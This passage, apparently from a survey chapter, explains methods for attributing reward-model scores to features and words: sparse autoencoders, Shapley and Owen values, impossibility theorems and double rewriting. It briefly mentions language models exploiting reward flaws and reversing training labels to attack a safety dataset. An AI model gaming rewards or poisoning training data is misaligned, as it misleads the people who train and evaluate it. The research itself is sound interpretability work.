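The reward layer computes the score as w · h + b. Let ε be the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Replacing h with ĥ + ε gives

score = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + b + w · ε

Nadaf calls w · d the feature's reward alignment. It is the number of points that each unit of activity adds to the score. Nadaf leaves out the last term and writes the sum as an approximation, but with that term it is exact. In a margin the constants cancel, and each feature contributes the difference in its activity times its alignment. An invented example has three features:

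| Feature | Activity in A | Activity in B | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Apology | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bulleted list | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | 0.7 |
| Margin | | | | 3.0 |

The residual of 0.7 is known exactly for this pair, because the analyst has both h and ĥ, but its content is unknown.

The residual can be large even when the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states well overall. Suppose w has length 1, hidden states have length 100 and errors have length 10. The autoencoder then misses only 1 percent of each hidden state's squared length, but an error pointing along w would change the score by 10 points, more than Skywork-Reward's average margin in any category. An error in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.16 points, because two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions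 of Skywork-Reward's hidden state are usually nearly perpendicular. *IR³* (2026), a method for finding flaws in rewards that language models exploit, therefore adds a training term that penalizes errors along w.

The autoencoder can also be trained on a model other than the reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) corrects biases in reward models using ready-made autoencoders, each with 131,072 features, trained on the base language model Llama-3.1-8B. It first tests which autoencoder best preserves a reward model's behaviour when the reconstruction replaces the original hidden state.

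The sum applies to the final hidden state, and the last normalization complicates it, as it does the split over layers. For an autoencoder on an earlier layer, w · d measures only a feature's direct effect. Nadaf's library calculates the alignments, but Nadaf had not yet tested how much of the reward the top features account for.

### Removing features from a preference model

In an early experiment, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model), with about 32,000 features per layer. From a public dataset of roughly 160,000 response pairs, they took the 2,000 with the largest margins. They estimated every feature's effect on the score from the gradient of the model's output, then removed the 300 features that looked most important, one at a time, to measure their effects directly.

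One feature was active on the phrase "I don't know". Removing it raised a preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The feature was not active on the rejected response, so that score stayed the same and the margin grew by 1.2 points.

The researchers then wrote their own test responses. The model scored made-up web addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Separate features responded to "https", slashes, dots and "com", and removing the five strongest together did not close the gap. Repeating an earlier answer also lowered the score. Across five questions and several phrasings, removing the repetition features raised the scores of exact repeats, had a small effect on paraphrases and did not affect the comparison answers, but part of the difference remained.

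Some of the remaining gap may come from features that the search missed, and some from other differences between the test responses, such as whether they ended with punctuation. As with patching, the separate effects also do not necessarily add up to the whole gap.

The experiment shows that these features affect the score, and by how much in particular texts. But the search covered only pairs with unusually large margins, so its results are weak evidence about what causes the preference in ordinary pairs. The experiment also did not compare the method with the easier one of reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they share and editing a few by hand.

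### Building the features into the score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the reconstruction error by changing the reward model. Their design, SARM, starts with an autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded all the later layers and the decoder, and attached a linear reward layer directly to the feature activities:

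score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Training on people's preferences updated the reward layer and the remaining lower layers but left the encoder fixed. The whole margin passes through the features, so it can be split among them exactly. However, retraining the lower layers changes the hidden states that the encoder receives, so a feature may no longer respond to the same things as in the original language model.

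The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the standard test, compared with 71.8 for a version of Skywork-Reward with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5. The drop shows that the trained features help. But a reward computed from the random layer would also split exactly into a sum of parts, so an exact split is not evidence that the parts mean anything.

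To name the features, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o sentences that activated each one. The results are uneven. GPT-4o linked feature 60427 to "ethical considerations", but the feature's examples include both a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email and an ordinary closing line inviting further questions. A sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

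To test control over the score, they also multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while all other scores, including those of bad responses to the same prompts, barely changed. In SARM, changing a feature's weight can only affect responses in which that feature is active, so the test shows that this feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts. The size of the rise depends on the constant.

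### Activity is not contribution

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, select features by comparing how active they are in preferred and rejected responses. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs focused on safety, and placed an autoencoder with 16,384 features three-quarters of the way through each network. Each feature's contrast score is

(activity in preferred − activity in rejected) / (total activity + C)

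where C is the average total activity across features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the strongest contrasts from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that received a 5. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time.

The feature with the strongest contrast, number 1472, scored 0.59, which means it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to harmful subjects, which a good refusal often names. In that case, its rating of 5 for relevance to safety could be right, even though the description would lead a reader to expect a lower reward.

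The contrast score also ignores how activity affects the reward. A feature whose activity differs by 10 units and whose alignment is 0.01 adds 0.1 points to a margin. Another that differs by 1 unit and has an alignment of 2 adds 2 points, so ranking by activity would put them in the wrong order.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to choose which training labels to reverse, then trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after they reversed 5 percent of the labels.

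| Pairs chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By reward margin | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features identify the pairs from which a model learns about safety. Identifying these pairs is useful for cleaning or attacking a dataset, but it doesn't measure how many points any feature adds to a margin.

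Success at predicting preferences is even weaker evidence about individual features. Liu, Li and colleagues selected 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They projected each hidden state onto these 256 features' directions and trained a small network to turn the results into a score.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
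|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Feature activities | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected directions' accuracy on all three datasets, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model has found the right features. The feature activities, which a decomposition would report, were less accurate than the selected directions on every dataset.

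### Giving features their names in advance

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by naming features before training. It reserves one feature each for length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Its autoencoder reconstructs the difference between two responses' hidden states, and extra training terms tie each reserved feature to its attribute. For example, one term makes the length feature follow differences in word count, and another uses pairs in which a response has been lengthened or shortened to make the feature move in the right direction.

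Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes, such as the rewriting model's own phrasing. The autoencoder therefore has an extra feature for changes common to all the rewrites, which keeps them from being attributed to length or confidence.

The supervision improved the match between features and attributes. In an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same pairs, the best feature for each attribute had an average correlation of 0.26 with the measured attribute. With supervision, the correlation was 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 still accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in a measurement, so "length" is only an approximate name for the length feature.

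BiasReducer then reduces the reward layer's dependence on selected attributes, without retraining the rest of the model. For each new dataset, it chooses the attributes from the responses and their scores, without using data on which responses people preferred. The table gives average accuracy across five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | One attribute edited | Several edited |
|---|---|---|---|
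| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

With several edits, the gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The gains also carried over to training. A language model trained with one of the edited reward models wrote answers averaging 285 words instead of 331, and an independent AI judge rated them slightly higher.

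In the first two benchmarks, the better response is always the plainer or shorter one, so an edit that penalized length too heavily would also raise accuracy. Liu, Miao and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much accuracy each edit may lose on ordinary pairs, but the limit does not show that an edit removes the right amount.

### One concept, several features

Most dictionaries have no reserved features, and a single idea can be spread across several features. The preference model had separate features for different parts of a web address. SARM has one feature for "harmful actions and advice", another for instructions for illegal acts and a third for violence and crime, all with negative weights. Merging these three could change which item contributes most to a margin, as with ArmoRM's two helpfulness labels.

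Training itself encourages a related problem called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature is a special case of another, building the general feature into the specific one lowers the penalty on activity. Suppose that politeness is worth 1 point and saying thank you another 0.5. For a response that says thank you, an autoencoder could activate both features, or it could build politeness into the "thank you" feature and activate only that. Both options reconstruct the hidden state perfectly, but the second uses less activity. The second also attributes all 1.5 points to "thank you" and none to politeness, and removing the politeness feature would not change this response's score.

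The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features had a close match in the other run. Even a feature with a convincing name could fail to reappear. One feature in a smaller model responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in a second run was almost unrelated.

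In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in another run about 75 percent of the time. Removing the features that almost never reappeared damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. These details may matter more to a reward model, which can reward exclamation marks, than to a model predicting the next word.

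Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of the hidden state, but divide it up differently. This can change every feature's contribution within a group without changing the group's total. Suppose that two responses differ by 3 units in one direction and 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, and that the reward layer adds 1 point per unit of the first and subtracts 1 point per unit of the second. With a dictionary of these two directions, the contributions are 3 and −1. With a dictionary of the two diagonals between them, the contributions are 0 and 2, because moving along one of the diagonals doesn't change the reward. Both pairs add up to 2 points. Changing the omitted category likewise changed the amounts within the explained part of a wage gap, but not their total.

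A stable feature can still be mislabeled. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts. Features that seemed to identify good reasoning mostly tracked whether a text had the form of a finished solution. The high-reward texts were also longer.

### What a successful edit proves

Defenders of these methods can fairly use edits to answer the worry that a feature merely accompanies high scores. If removing a feature changes the score in the way its name suggests, the feature affects the score, whatever another dictionary would have called it. Edits are much less convincing as evidence of where a preference is stored or how much of the gap a feature accounts for.

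Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at particular places in a language model and found that edits at random places could be as effective as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly found that measurements of where a model stored a fact explained at most 3.2 percent of the variance in how well an edit worked, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

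BiasReducer provides a direct comparison for reward models. The feature sum assigns points using each feature's decoder direction, d. When Liu, Miao and colleagues edited the reward layer along those directions, accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks. Their successful single edits, which gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, used a different direction, found by measuring how the whole hidden state varies with the feature's activity. If the reconstruction is accurate, that direction is

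C = Var(f₁)d₁ + Cov(f₁, f₂)d₂ + Cov(f₁, f₃)d₃ + …

It therefore includes every feature that tends to vary with the chosen one. Suppose the reward layer gives 0.1 points per unit of length and 1 point per unit of detail. Suppose also that length has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with detail, and that their directions are at right angles. Removing the reward layer's dependence on C changes its weight on length from 0.1 to −0.45 and its weight on detail from 1 to 0.56. This "length" edit could do very well on a test where the better answers are short. But if one response has one more unit of length and one more unit of detail than another, the edit cuts its lead from 1.1 points to about 0.1, even though length contributed only 0.1 points to the original lead. Reducing the reward for detail accounts for 0.44 points of the cut.

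Removing a feature along its own direction avoids this mixing, but the result depends on the autoencoder's layer. At the final hidden state, with the normalization held fixed, removing a feature changes the score by exactly its activity times its alignment. The same is true in SARM. This change must match the feature's term in the sum, so the match is not independent evidence for the amount attributed to the feature or for its name. Removing a feature at an earlier layer does provide new information, but like patching, it measures a total effect, not a share of the margin.

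## Attributing a score to words and passages

Attributing a score to words and passages doesn't require a dictionary of features, because they are visible in the response. An attribution method can divide the score among them by running the reward model on versions of the text with some parts missing. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which assigns each part an amount so that the amounts always add up to the total being divided. However, these amounts depend on how the analyst splits the text into parts, removes a part and fills the gap.

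### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Here the members are the parts of a response, and v(S) is the reward model's score for a text that keeps only the parts in the set S. With n parts in all, part i receives

amount for i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of parts in S and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The formula is therefore the same average over all orders that divided the credit between length and correctness in the first invented reward model.

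It is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the amounts add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty text.
- Symmetry: two parts that always add the same amount receive the same credit.
- Null player: a part that never changes the score receives nothing.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each part's amount is the sum of its amounts for those two.

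The efficiency property makes the result a decomposition. It holds because, in any order, the changes lead step by step from the empty text to the full one.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to refreeze thawed chicken. The response is "Yes, if it thawed in the fridge and spent no more than two days there", and an invented reward model gives these scores:

| Parts kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
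| Yes | 1 |
| Fridge condition | 0 |
| Two-day condition | 0 |
| Yes, fridge condition | 3 |
| Yes, two-day condition | 1 |
| Both conditions | 0 |
| All three | 6 |

There are six orders in which to add the parts:

| Order | Yes | Fridge | Two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, fridge, two days | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Yes, two days, fridge | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Fridge, yes, two days | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fridge, two days, yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
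| Two days, yes, fridge | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Two days, fridge, yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Three parts require 8 scores, but 20 parts would require more than a million.

### Grouping words by grammar

The Owen value, which Koh used for bundles of attributes, takes less computation because it counts only the orders in which members of a group stay together. The two conditions about the chicken form one clause, so grouping them excludes the two orders in which "Yes" comes between them. The amounts become 3.5 for "Yes", 1.75 for the fridge condition and 0.75 for the two-day condition. Grouping "Yes" with the fridge condition instead gives 2.75, 1.75 and 1.5, in the same order, which doubles the credit for the two-day condition.

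*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to train language models. Ordinarily, a language model receives its reward only at the end of a response, which gives it little information about which words contributed to the reward. SCAR instead gives the model each part's share of the reward as soon as it finishes writing that part. The parts are single tokens in very short responses, phrases found by a parser in medium-length ones, and sentences in long ones. Using the Owen value reduces the number of scorings from exponential to quadratic in the number of parts.

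The team compared SCAR with ordinary training and with spreading the reward evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward on new prompts.

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2 percent of the time, and its helpful answers 56.3 percent of the time. On the summaries, a thousand training steps took 48 hours of computing when SCAR divided the reward among tokens and 7 hours when it divided the reward among phrases. The two versions earned similar rewards, but each was run only once.

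### Learning how much to trust each attribution

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a weighted combination of several attributions in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. One comes from SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. Another comes from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of many masked versions of a text. A third uses the reward model's attention to each token. Bayesian optimization chooses the weights by trying one set, training the language model briefly, measuring its reward on held-out prompts and using the results so far to pick the next set. The search ran for 25 rounds.

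The win rates below are against the language model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length.

| Training signal | Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimized weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimized weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

Adding attention should not have made the results worse, because the search could have set attention's weight to zero. Koo and colleagues suspect that the search did not try enough combinations.

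In practice they calculate Owen values, which they state provably equal Shapley values. The chicken example shows that the two can differ.

### Why better training is weak evidence

SCAR proves that its way of dividing the reward within a response does not change which language model is best, because the total reward for a complete response stays the same. The proof requires only that the divided rewards add up to that total, so it would also apply to an even split, which contains no information about which words mattered.

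Koo and colleagues likewise use a search that selects weights by the reward they produce in training, and they do not test whether the resulting credits describe the score correctly. Their method also converts the attributions into positive shares before multiplying by the total reward. If three parts have attributions of 1, −1 and −2, the total is −2 and the standard conversion gives shares of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The resulting credits are −1.69, −0.23 and −0.08, so the only part that raised the score receives the largest penalty.

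*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that useful training signals can be poor explanations. Wu and colleagues start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and define a token's influence as the fall in score when a neutral token replaces it. They estimate this for all tokens at once from the model's gradient. These influences need not add up to the score. In the chicken example, removing each part separately from the full response lowers the score by 6, 5 and 3, a total of 14. Wu and colleagues therefore convert the sizes of the influences into shares and use them to add to each token's reward or penalty.

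They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 50.6 percent when every token received the reward of its step, 52.6 percent when the reward was adjusted for whether each token raised or lowered the score, and 53.8 percent when the adjustment ignored that distinction. The most accurate method therefore discarded the sign of each token's contribution, but an explanation of the score would need that sign.

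### Scoring broken text

Nobody would write most of the texts that are scored to compute a Shapley value. A fragment such as "If it thawed in the fridge" is a poor answer to any question, and reward models learn from complete responses. *SCAR* acknowledges that its method assumes a reward model can score partial text meaningfully. Zhang (2025), one of its authors, criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial responses unlike the training data and says that SCAR solves the problem, in a research proposal titled *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*. But SCAR also scores incomplete text, with blanks in place of the missing words.

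The damage matters only if it differs between parts. If the reward model deducted 2 points from every incomplete version of the chicken response, the deductions would cancel by symmetry. Suppose instead that it deducts 3 points from any fragment that lacks "Yes". The full response still scores 6, but the amounts change from 3, 2 and 1 to 5, 1 and 0, so "Yes" gains 2 points because of how the model scores fragments.

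An example in *SCAR* may show this effect. A film review describes some scenes as disturbing to sit through but praises the story. The word "moving" receives 4.0 points and "powerful" 2.2, which makes sense for a reward based on positive sentiment. But "disturbing" receives only −0.5, while "sit" receives −1.8. There is no obvious reason for "sit" to count more heavily against a film, but blanking it out may disrupt the sentence and so change the score.

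One remedy is to train the model to handle gaps in its input, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes. Training a reward model this way would produce a different model from the one whose scores needed explaining. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deletes nothing. It runs the language model over its full response again, with and without information about how a reward is checked, and credits the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. This can locate relevant words, but the changes have no sign and do not add up to a score.

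### What fills the gap

A blank is also a reference point. Suppose the reward model scores the chicken response at 6 with "Yes", at 0 with "Yes" blanked out, and at −4 with "No" in its place. Then "Yes" is worth 6 points compared with a blank and 10 compared with "No".

Wu and colleagues tested four replacements for a token. Average accuracy was 53.8 percent with the padding token that fills unused space, 52.5 percent with the average of the whole vocabulary, 51.4 percent with a list of zeros and 50.3 percent with the marker that ends a response. The last result is below the 50.6 percent they got without dividing a step's reward. They suggest that the end marker does badly because it signals a finished answer, which affects the model's judgement.

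*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common ways to represent a missing feature: use a fixed substitute, average over substitutes drawn without regard to the rest of the input, or average over substitutes that are likely given the rest. The two averages agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Cao and colleagues say that ideally they would let the language model rewrite the missing parts and average the resulting scores. This would avoid broken text, but a predictable word could lose credit to the words that predict it.

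The amounts also depend on the score of the empty text, which *SCAR* sets to 0 although a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives every version of the chicken response 6 points less than before, which changes no preference. With the empty text still fixed at 0, each of the three parts loses 2 points and the amounts become 1, 0 and −1, so the two-day condition now appears to lower the score. Using the reward model's actual score for the empty text avoids this, because that score shifts too.

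### Qualities that belong to no passage

Some qualities, such as consistency, depend on how sentences relate and can't be located in any one of them. Suppose a response says in one sentence that a train leaves at 9 and takes two hours, and in the next that it arrives at noon. The reward model gives 2 points to either sentence alone but 1 point to both together, because they contradict each other. Each sentence adds 2 points if it is added first and subtracts 1 if it is added second, so its average score is 0.5. Both scores are small and positive, and neither shows that the sentences contradict each other.

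Tone and length are also hard to attribute to particular passages. A friendly tone may run through every sentence, and every sentence adds length, so the effects of both are spread across the scores of all the passages and don't get separate scores. Scoring larger passages can keep both sides of a contradiction together, but it also combines good and bad material into a single score.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) builds the choice into the reward model by training it to score individual sentences from preferences between whole responses. Such a model would still have to assign the penalty for the contradiction to one of the two sentences or split it between them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten reward models rank single tokens and found large differences, even between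 models from the same developer. A word's credit under one reward model may therefore be a poor guide to its credit under another.

### Two responses have no common list

Splitting the margin between two responses is harder than splitting a single score. Two workers can be compared on years of schooling, but two responses may not have a single sentence in common. The analyst therefore has to attribute each score separately and subtract one list of attributions from the other.

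Subtracting one response's word scores from the other's can give credit to words that both responses contain. Suppose the rival response about the chicken is "Yes, as long as it smells fine". It scores 2, while "Yes" alone scores 1 and the rest alone scores 0, so "Yes" receives 1.5 points and the rest receives 0.5. The first response scores 6, which makes the margin 4. "Yes" received 3 points in that response, so it contributes 1.5 points to the margin even though both responses begin with it. The analyst could instead keep "Yes" in every version and score only what follows. The rest of the first response then adds 5 points and the rest of the second adds 1, so the difference between the endings accounts for the whole margin of 4.

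The two lists may also have different references. If the analyst replaces every token with a blank, a long response becomes a longer row of blanks than a short one. Suppose the reward model scores these rows 0.4 and 0.1. The amounts then add up to the margin minus 0.3, and no passage accounts for the missing 0.3. Starting both attributions from the same empty text removes this gap.

*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) argues that preferences between two items need their own definition of v, and that joining the items' features into one list causes errors. That definition is easier to construct for two products, which both have a price and a weight, than for two pieces of free text.

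An analyst could match sentences that serve the same purpose in the two responses, such as answering the question or giving reasons, and then swap one pair at a time. Someone has to decide which sentences match, and a warning that appears in just one response can only be swapped with a blank. Some of the mixed responses will also contradict themselves, for instance when a "Yes" from one response precedes the other's reasons for saying no. Their low scores would then affect the amounts attributed to both passages.

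### The impossibility theorem

Amounts that add up can still mislead people about what a change to the input would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its amounts add up to the output minus the average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the amount it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the reference to the input.

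Suppose two reward models score responses only by length, and both give 0 points at 100 words and 1 point at 300. With 100 words as the reference, any complete method attributes 1 point to length at 300 words in both models. But the first model's reward rises steadily with length, while the second's rises to 2 points at 200 words and then falls steadily. Adding 50 words to the 300-word response therefore raises its score by 0.25 in the first model and lowers it by 0.5 in the second.

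Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any amount credited to a feature, and any way the output could change near the input, some model has both. Someone who sees only the amounts therefore can't reliably tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output. If a test based on the amounts is guaranteed to be right 70 percent of the time when the output would fall, it is guaranteed to be right at most 30 percent of the time when the output would rise. Answering "falling" at random 70 percent of the time, without looking at the model, would do as well.

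The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, with some of the reference lying further away, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. The theorem also covers the worst model in the class, and trained models might behave better. To check, the paper tests ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none trained on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in nearly all the tests. Plain gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets, though not on the images.

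The theorem doesn't directly cover the Shapley values in *SCAR*, because it applies to features that vary continuously and a passage is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a passage has only two. Even so, Shapley values fail in a similar way in the train example. Both sentences have positive values, yet deleting either one raises the score from 1 to 2.

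### Ways around the theorem

Later work has added to the criticism and looked for alternatives. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that Shapley values can rank features irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when different models fit the data about equally well. The proof concerns whether a ranking stays the same across models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask what an attribution reveals about one model.

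Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by giving up completeness. They keep a form of linearity, defining attributions for very simple functions and adding these together to handle complex models. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. For a model with two features that always outputs 1, this version assigns 1 to each feature, a total of 2. The method may work well for other questions, but it cannot split a margin, because the attributions don't add up to it.

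The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution. Complete and linear methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's sensitivity to ten features more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. Testing a particular edit takes far fewer runs, because scoring the response before and after the edit gives the exact effect on that text's score.

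## Rewriting a response to change one attribute

Editing a response shows how an attribute, such as length or sentiment, affects its score only if the edit changes that attribute and nothing else. Language models can rewrite thousands of responses cheaply, but they tend to tidy up other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by rewriting every response twice and averaging the results. Researchers who want to explain a single preference can't average across many responses, so they try several rewrites of the same two responses.

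### A difference in averages is not an effect

The simplest way to estimate how much an attribute changes a reward model's score is to label a collection of responses, average the scores separately for those with and without the attribute, and subtract. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. Suppose the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more typos. A reward model whose scores fall with typos but don't depend on sentiment will give the negative reviews lower scores, so the naive estimate will show a preference for positive sentiment that doesn't exist. Collecting more reviews of the same kind will not remove the error.

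The causal effect compares each response with a version of itself that differs only in the attribute:

effect = average over responses of (score with the attribute − score without it)

Only one of the two versions is in the data, but the analyst can have the missing one written and then score it.

### What else the rewriter changes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models with responses that a language model has rewritten to change one attribute. It calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treats the language model's rewrites as approximations. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies AI judges, notes that a rewrite can pass quality checks and still alter the content being evaluated.

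In one of their published examples, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to lengthen an answer and change nothing else. The answer began, without a capital letter, "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". GPT-4o returned polished prose about how the controls of such games had developed, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened the new version, the score fell only to 0.147, so about four-fifths of the rise remained, probably because the second rewrite kept the polish.

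### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues use the second rewrite as the basis for comparison. For a response that lacks the attribute, the procedure is:

1. A language model rewrites the response to add the attribute.
2. The language model rewrites the result to take the attribute out again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the analyst subtracts the second score from the first.

For a response that already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so the analyst subtracts the first score from the second. The original response's score plays no part in either case. Both rewrites have been through the language model, so both should have its habits:

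score with the attribute = true value with it + rewriting error

score without the attribute = true value without it + rewriting error

The two errors can differ for any one response, but if they are equal on average, they cancel when the analyst averages over many responses.

The team's example uses film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't affect their scores, whether the review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30 percent of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. The reward model FsfairX then scored two of the reviews and their rewrites as follows.

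| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt, starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Correctly spelt, starts with a consonant | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The misspelt review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the first two words so that the review started with "Great", and also corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, made from the first, begins with "It" again but keeps the correct spelling. It scores the same as the first, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. For the second review, which had no typos, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0, and comparing the two rewrites gives −0.1.

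The extra rewrite doubles the amount of text to generate, but rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the team only about $60.

### Two tests with known answers

The vowel test has a known answer, because the true effect should be close to zero however many typos the vowel reviews contain. As the team increased the share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

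In the second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small classifier that scores how positive a text is. Length should make little difference to this score. They then selected film reviews to create a misleading association between length and positivity. At the start, half of the reviews in each group, positive and negative, were long. By the end, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the association grew stronger, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and the double-rewrite estimate did not.

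In both tests the right answer is about zero, so a method that shrank every effect towards zero would also pass. A third test used helpfulness, which should raise ArmoRM's scores. As the team made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, so this test can show that the estimate is stable but not that it is the right size.

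### How much length bias remains

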